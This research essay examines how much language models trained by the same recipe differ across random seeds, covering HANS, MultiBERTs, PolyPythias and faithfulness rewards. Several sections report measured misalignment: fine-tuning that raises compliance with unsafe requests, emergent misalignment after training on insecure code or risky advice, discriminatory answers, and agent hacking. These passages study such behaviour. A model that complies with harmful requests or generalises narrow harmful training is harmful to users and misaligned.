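The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. On pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer, the copies scored between 5% and 55%. On pairs that swap subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66%.

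A copy that always relied on shared words would score 0% on these pairs, and guessing would score 50%. The copies therefore differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut, but even the best had not clearly learned to use syntax instead. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides them into "generalizing" and "heuristic" models and matches this division to the two clusters.

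As with the maze agents, the variation depended on the test. The copies were reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories of sentence pair.

How much copies differ also depends on the type of network. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on examples that fit two rules equally well. For some types, every copy learned the same rule, while for others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and some strongly preferred the other.

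### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues used a single pretrained BERT, so their experiment can't show how much pretraining contributes to the variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than they did on a reading test. Small variations in the training set-up may explain part of these differences in performance, but they show the risk of judging a recipe by one published model.

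Sellam and colleagues also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate uncertainty. It draws a random sample of the pretraining seeds and a separate random sample of the test examples, both with replacement, and recomputes the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average could vary with both the seeds and the test examples. They applied it to gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and reported that it can measure effects that a single pretrained model may not reveal.

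*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Pythia, a family of models that generate text. Together with the existing runs, this gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten 410-million-parameter models, whose training loss had suddenly spiked.

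The copies' individual answers agreed less than their average scores did. Agreement with a reference run settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer about 63% of the time.

Gender-bias scores varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. Poor test questions can make copies appear to have different preferences when they don't.

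Repeated pretraining is rare because it takes a lot of computation. One MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 TPU-hours (hours on one of Google's machine-learning chips). Estimating a share near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes 97 runs, which would occupy one chip for about 19 years, and BERT is very small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because larger models would have taken too much computation. They mention a group that trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the amount of text, each of those runs took about 12 times as much as one of the largest Pythia runs.

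### Differences that appear only after fine-tuning

Pretrained models that look alike can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small models on written statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to work out the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

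Across 278 pretraining seeds, the final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which ones did, since only two of the 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, the clearly good and clearly poor models stayed that way, and only those near the boundary varied much.

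They also paired the initial weights from each of ten pretraining runs with the data order from every run. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. The score depended on the combination of the two, which a crossed analysis would count as an interaction.

The models differed in their internal map of the cities. Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activations, and the two models' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%. When the poor models were trained to reproduce the good model's outputs instead, their outputs became more like the good model's, but their accuracy stayed near the bottom. Copying activations also improved Pythia models, but only when the deeper layers were copied.

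This experiment measured a skill in very small models. If dispositions behave the same way, a base model's answers may not show how its fine-tuned versions will turn out.

### Does a shared starting point make runs alike?

Most fine-tuned models start from one of a few published base models. Models fine-tuned from the same base share the chance effects of its pretraining, so they should be more alike than models pretrained separately.

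Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with 32 cognitive biases, such as loss aversion and a preference for the status quo, which are closer to preferences than to skills. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three seeds per combination. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge-test scores did, but some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

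The fine-tuned models resembled each other more when they shared a base model than when they shared instructions. On a measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot. The two base models also have different architectures, so the experiment can't show how similar base models would be if they differed only in pretraining seed.

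Fine-tuning can also produce highly repeatable changes in a model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics solutions with three seeds. The model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 94.4% to 49.8% after 20 steps, then recovered to 88.6% after 160. The standard deviation between seeds was only 1.8 points at step 20 and 0.6 points at step 160. The seed had little effect on the main pattern, though three runs can't rule out an occasional exception.

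Identical pretrained weights do not guarantee similar copies, however, since the 100 BERTs shared them and still varied widely on HANS. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* also compares 1,000 fine-tuned copies each of BERT and its larger version on recognizing paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. The estimates for an unlimited test set are 0.21 and 2.08 points. Real differences between copies therefore account for most of the larger model's variation, whereas the smaller model's came mostly from the choice of test examples.

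Yang and Park's boundary models suggest one way to reconcile these results. The fine-tuning seed may matter little if the base model strongly favours one outcome, but a lot if two outcomes are almost equally easy to reach. BERT may have been near such a boundary for HANS. Fine-tuning each of the 25 MultiBERTs many times on the same task would test this. If the explanation is right, only some of them should produce consistent copies.

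Which seeds to vary depends on the question. A company that offers fine-tuning of one base model needs to repeat only the fine-tuning, but a researcher studying a whole training method must also vary the base model's seed.

### Harmful answers

Even harmless fine-tuning data can make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially increased this share in all four combinations.

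The size of the change was less consistent. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%. If five identical models each answered 440 requests, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest scores by at most about 5 points on average. The seed probably affected the result, but this was the widest gap among many comparisons, so its typical effect was smaller.

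Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, can produce harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. They later used the term weird generalization for the wider pattern in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly. Emergent misalignment can appear with some random seeds and not others, as happened with three of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

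The choice of test questions can greatly change how different two runs appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule instead of the seed. They looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite fitting the training data at least as well. With the 24 questions from the original emergent misalignment work, the largest such gap in alignment was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions from other sets, it was only about 1.5 to 4 points.

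Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the small number of questions. Random variation in the answers can't be the main cause, because each run answered each of the 24 questions 100 times, so the standard error of its average is at most about 1 point. The runs therefore probably did behave differently on particular questions, and these differences cancelled out over a larger set. An average over hundreds of questions is a better measure of overall misalignment, but researchers should also compare runs question by question, as they would compare maze agents level by level.

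A single rate can also hide differences in the kind of harm. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could show very different mixes of these behaviours. They also warn that the usual tests can count lost capability as misalignment, much as a preference score can count a maze agent that cannot find its way as indifferent.

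Some of the differences that researchers attribute to chance may come from small changes to the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers normalized the data while preserving its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An effect this sensitive to the data may also be sensitive to the order of the examples, but only repeated runs on identical data would show that.

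Researchers don't always publish enough to show whether models trained by the same recipe differ. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex. The models then gave more discriminatory answers about people. For one Llama model, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 3.4% to 51.1%. The researchers repeated most experiments with three seeds but report only the means. Three runs near 51% would give this result, but so would runs at 20%, 50% and 83%. The increase appeared in all four models they tested, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual run, but its size could still vary greatly between runs.

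### A result that changed sign between runs

Reinforcement learning can add more variation, because a language model learning from rewards generates its own training data, as a maze agent does. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. One reward counted only whether the decision was correct. The other, the faithfulness reward, added a bonus if a correct decision depended on the reasoning.

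To measure how much the model's decisions depended on its reasoning, Mendi and Bent counted how often a decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how often it changed when they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. Before reinforcement learning, cutting the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%. The 12.6-point gap suggests that what the reasoning said had some influence on the decision. They trained the model three times with each reward and measured the gap in every run.

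| Reward | Run | Gap (points) | p-value within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | +4.6 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy only | 2 | −7.0 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy only | 3 | +11.0 | less than 0.001 |
| With faithfulness bonus | 1 | +8.0 | less than 0.001 |
| With faithfulness bonus | 2 | +11.0 | less than 0.001 |
| With faithfulness bonus | 3 | +6.3 | 0.0013 |

Every run gave a statistically significant result, but one accuracy run had the opposite sign from the other two. Each p-value applies only to the trained model it was computed for, because the tests treat conversations rather than runs as the replicates.

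The average gap was 2.9 points with the accuracy reward and 8.4 with the faithfulness reward. The difference of about 5.6 points is roughly equal to its standard error, calculated from the variation between runs. If Mendi and Bent had trained only one model with each reward, they would have seen one of nine possible pairs of runs, of which six favour the faithfulness reward, two favour the accuracy reward, and one is a tie. They conclude that researchers should compare rewards across training runs instead of test examples.

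The gap measures how the model reaches its decisions rather than what its goals are. Two copies with the same goal could still rely on their written reasoning to different degrees.

### Testing language models for different goals

Rates of harmful answers come closer to measuring a goal, but a model that gives such answers half the time may have no stable aim. Experiments with agents are more informative because an agent's actions lead to an outcome. But Sahu and Pandey measured corrective actions in web agents, and Deng and colleagues measured the onset of hacking, and neither measurement shows which goal a model ended with.

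Researchers could apply the method used for the maze agents directly to language models. For example, they could train copies of an assistant to book flights in a setting where the cheapest flight is always the fastest, then test them where the two differ. Each copy would get a preference score for cheap flights over fast ones and a capability score for completing the booking. Mendi and Bent ran their experiments on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, so fine-tuning a few dozen copies of a model the size of theirs may be practical.

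Varying the pretraining seed as well would be much harder. The public sets of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues list contain no model larger than 410 million parameters, and models of that size are probably too small to complete such tasks reliably.
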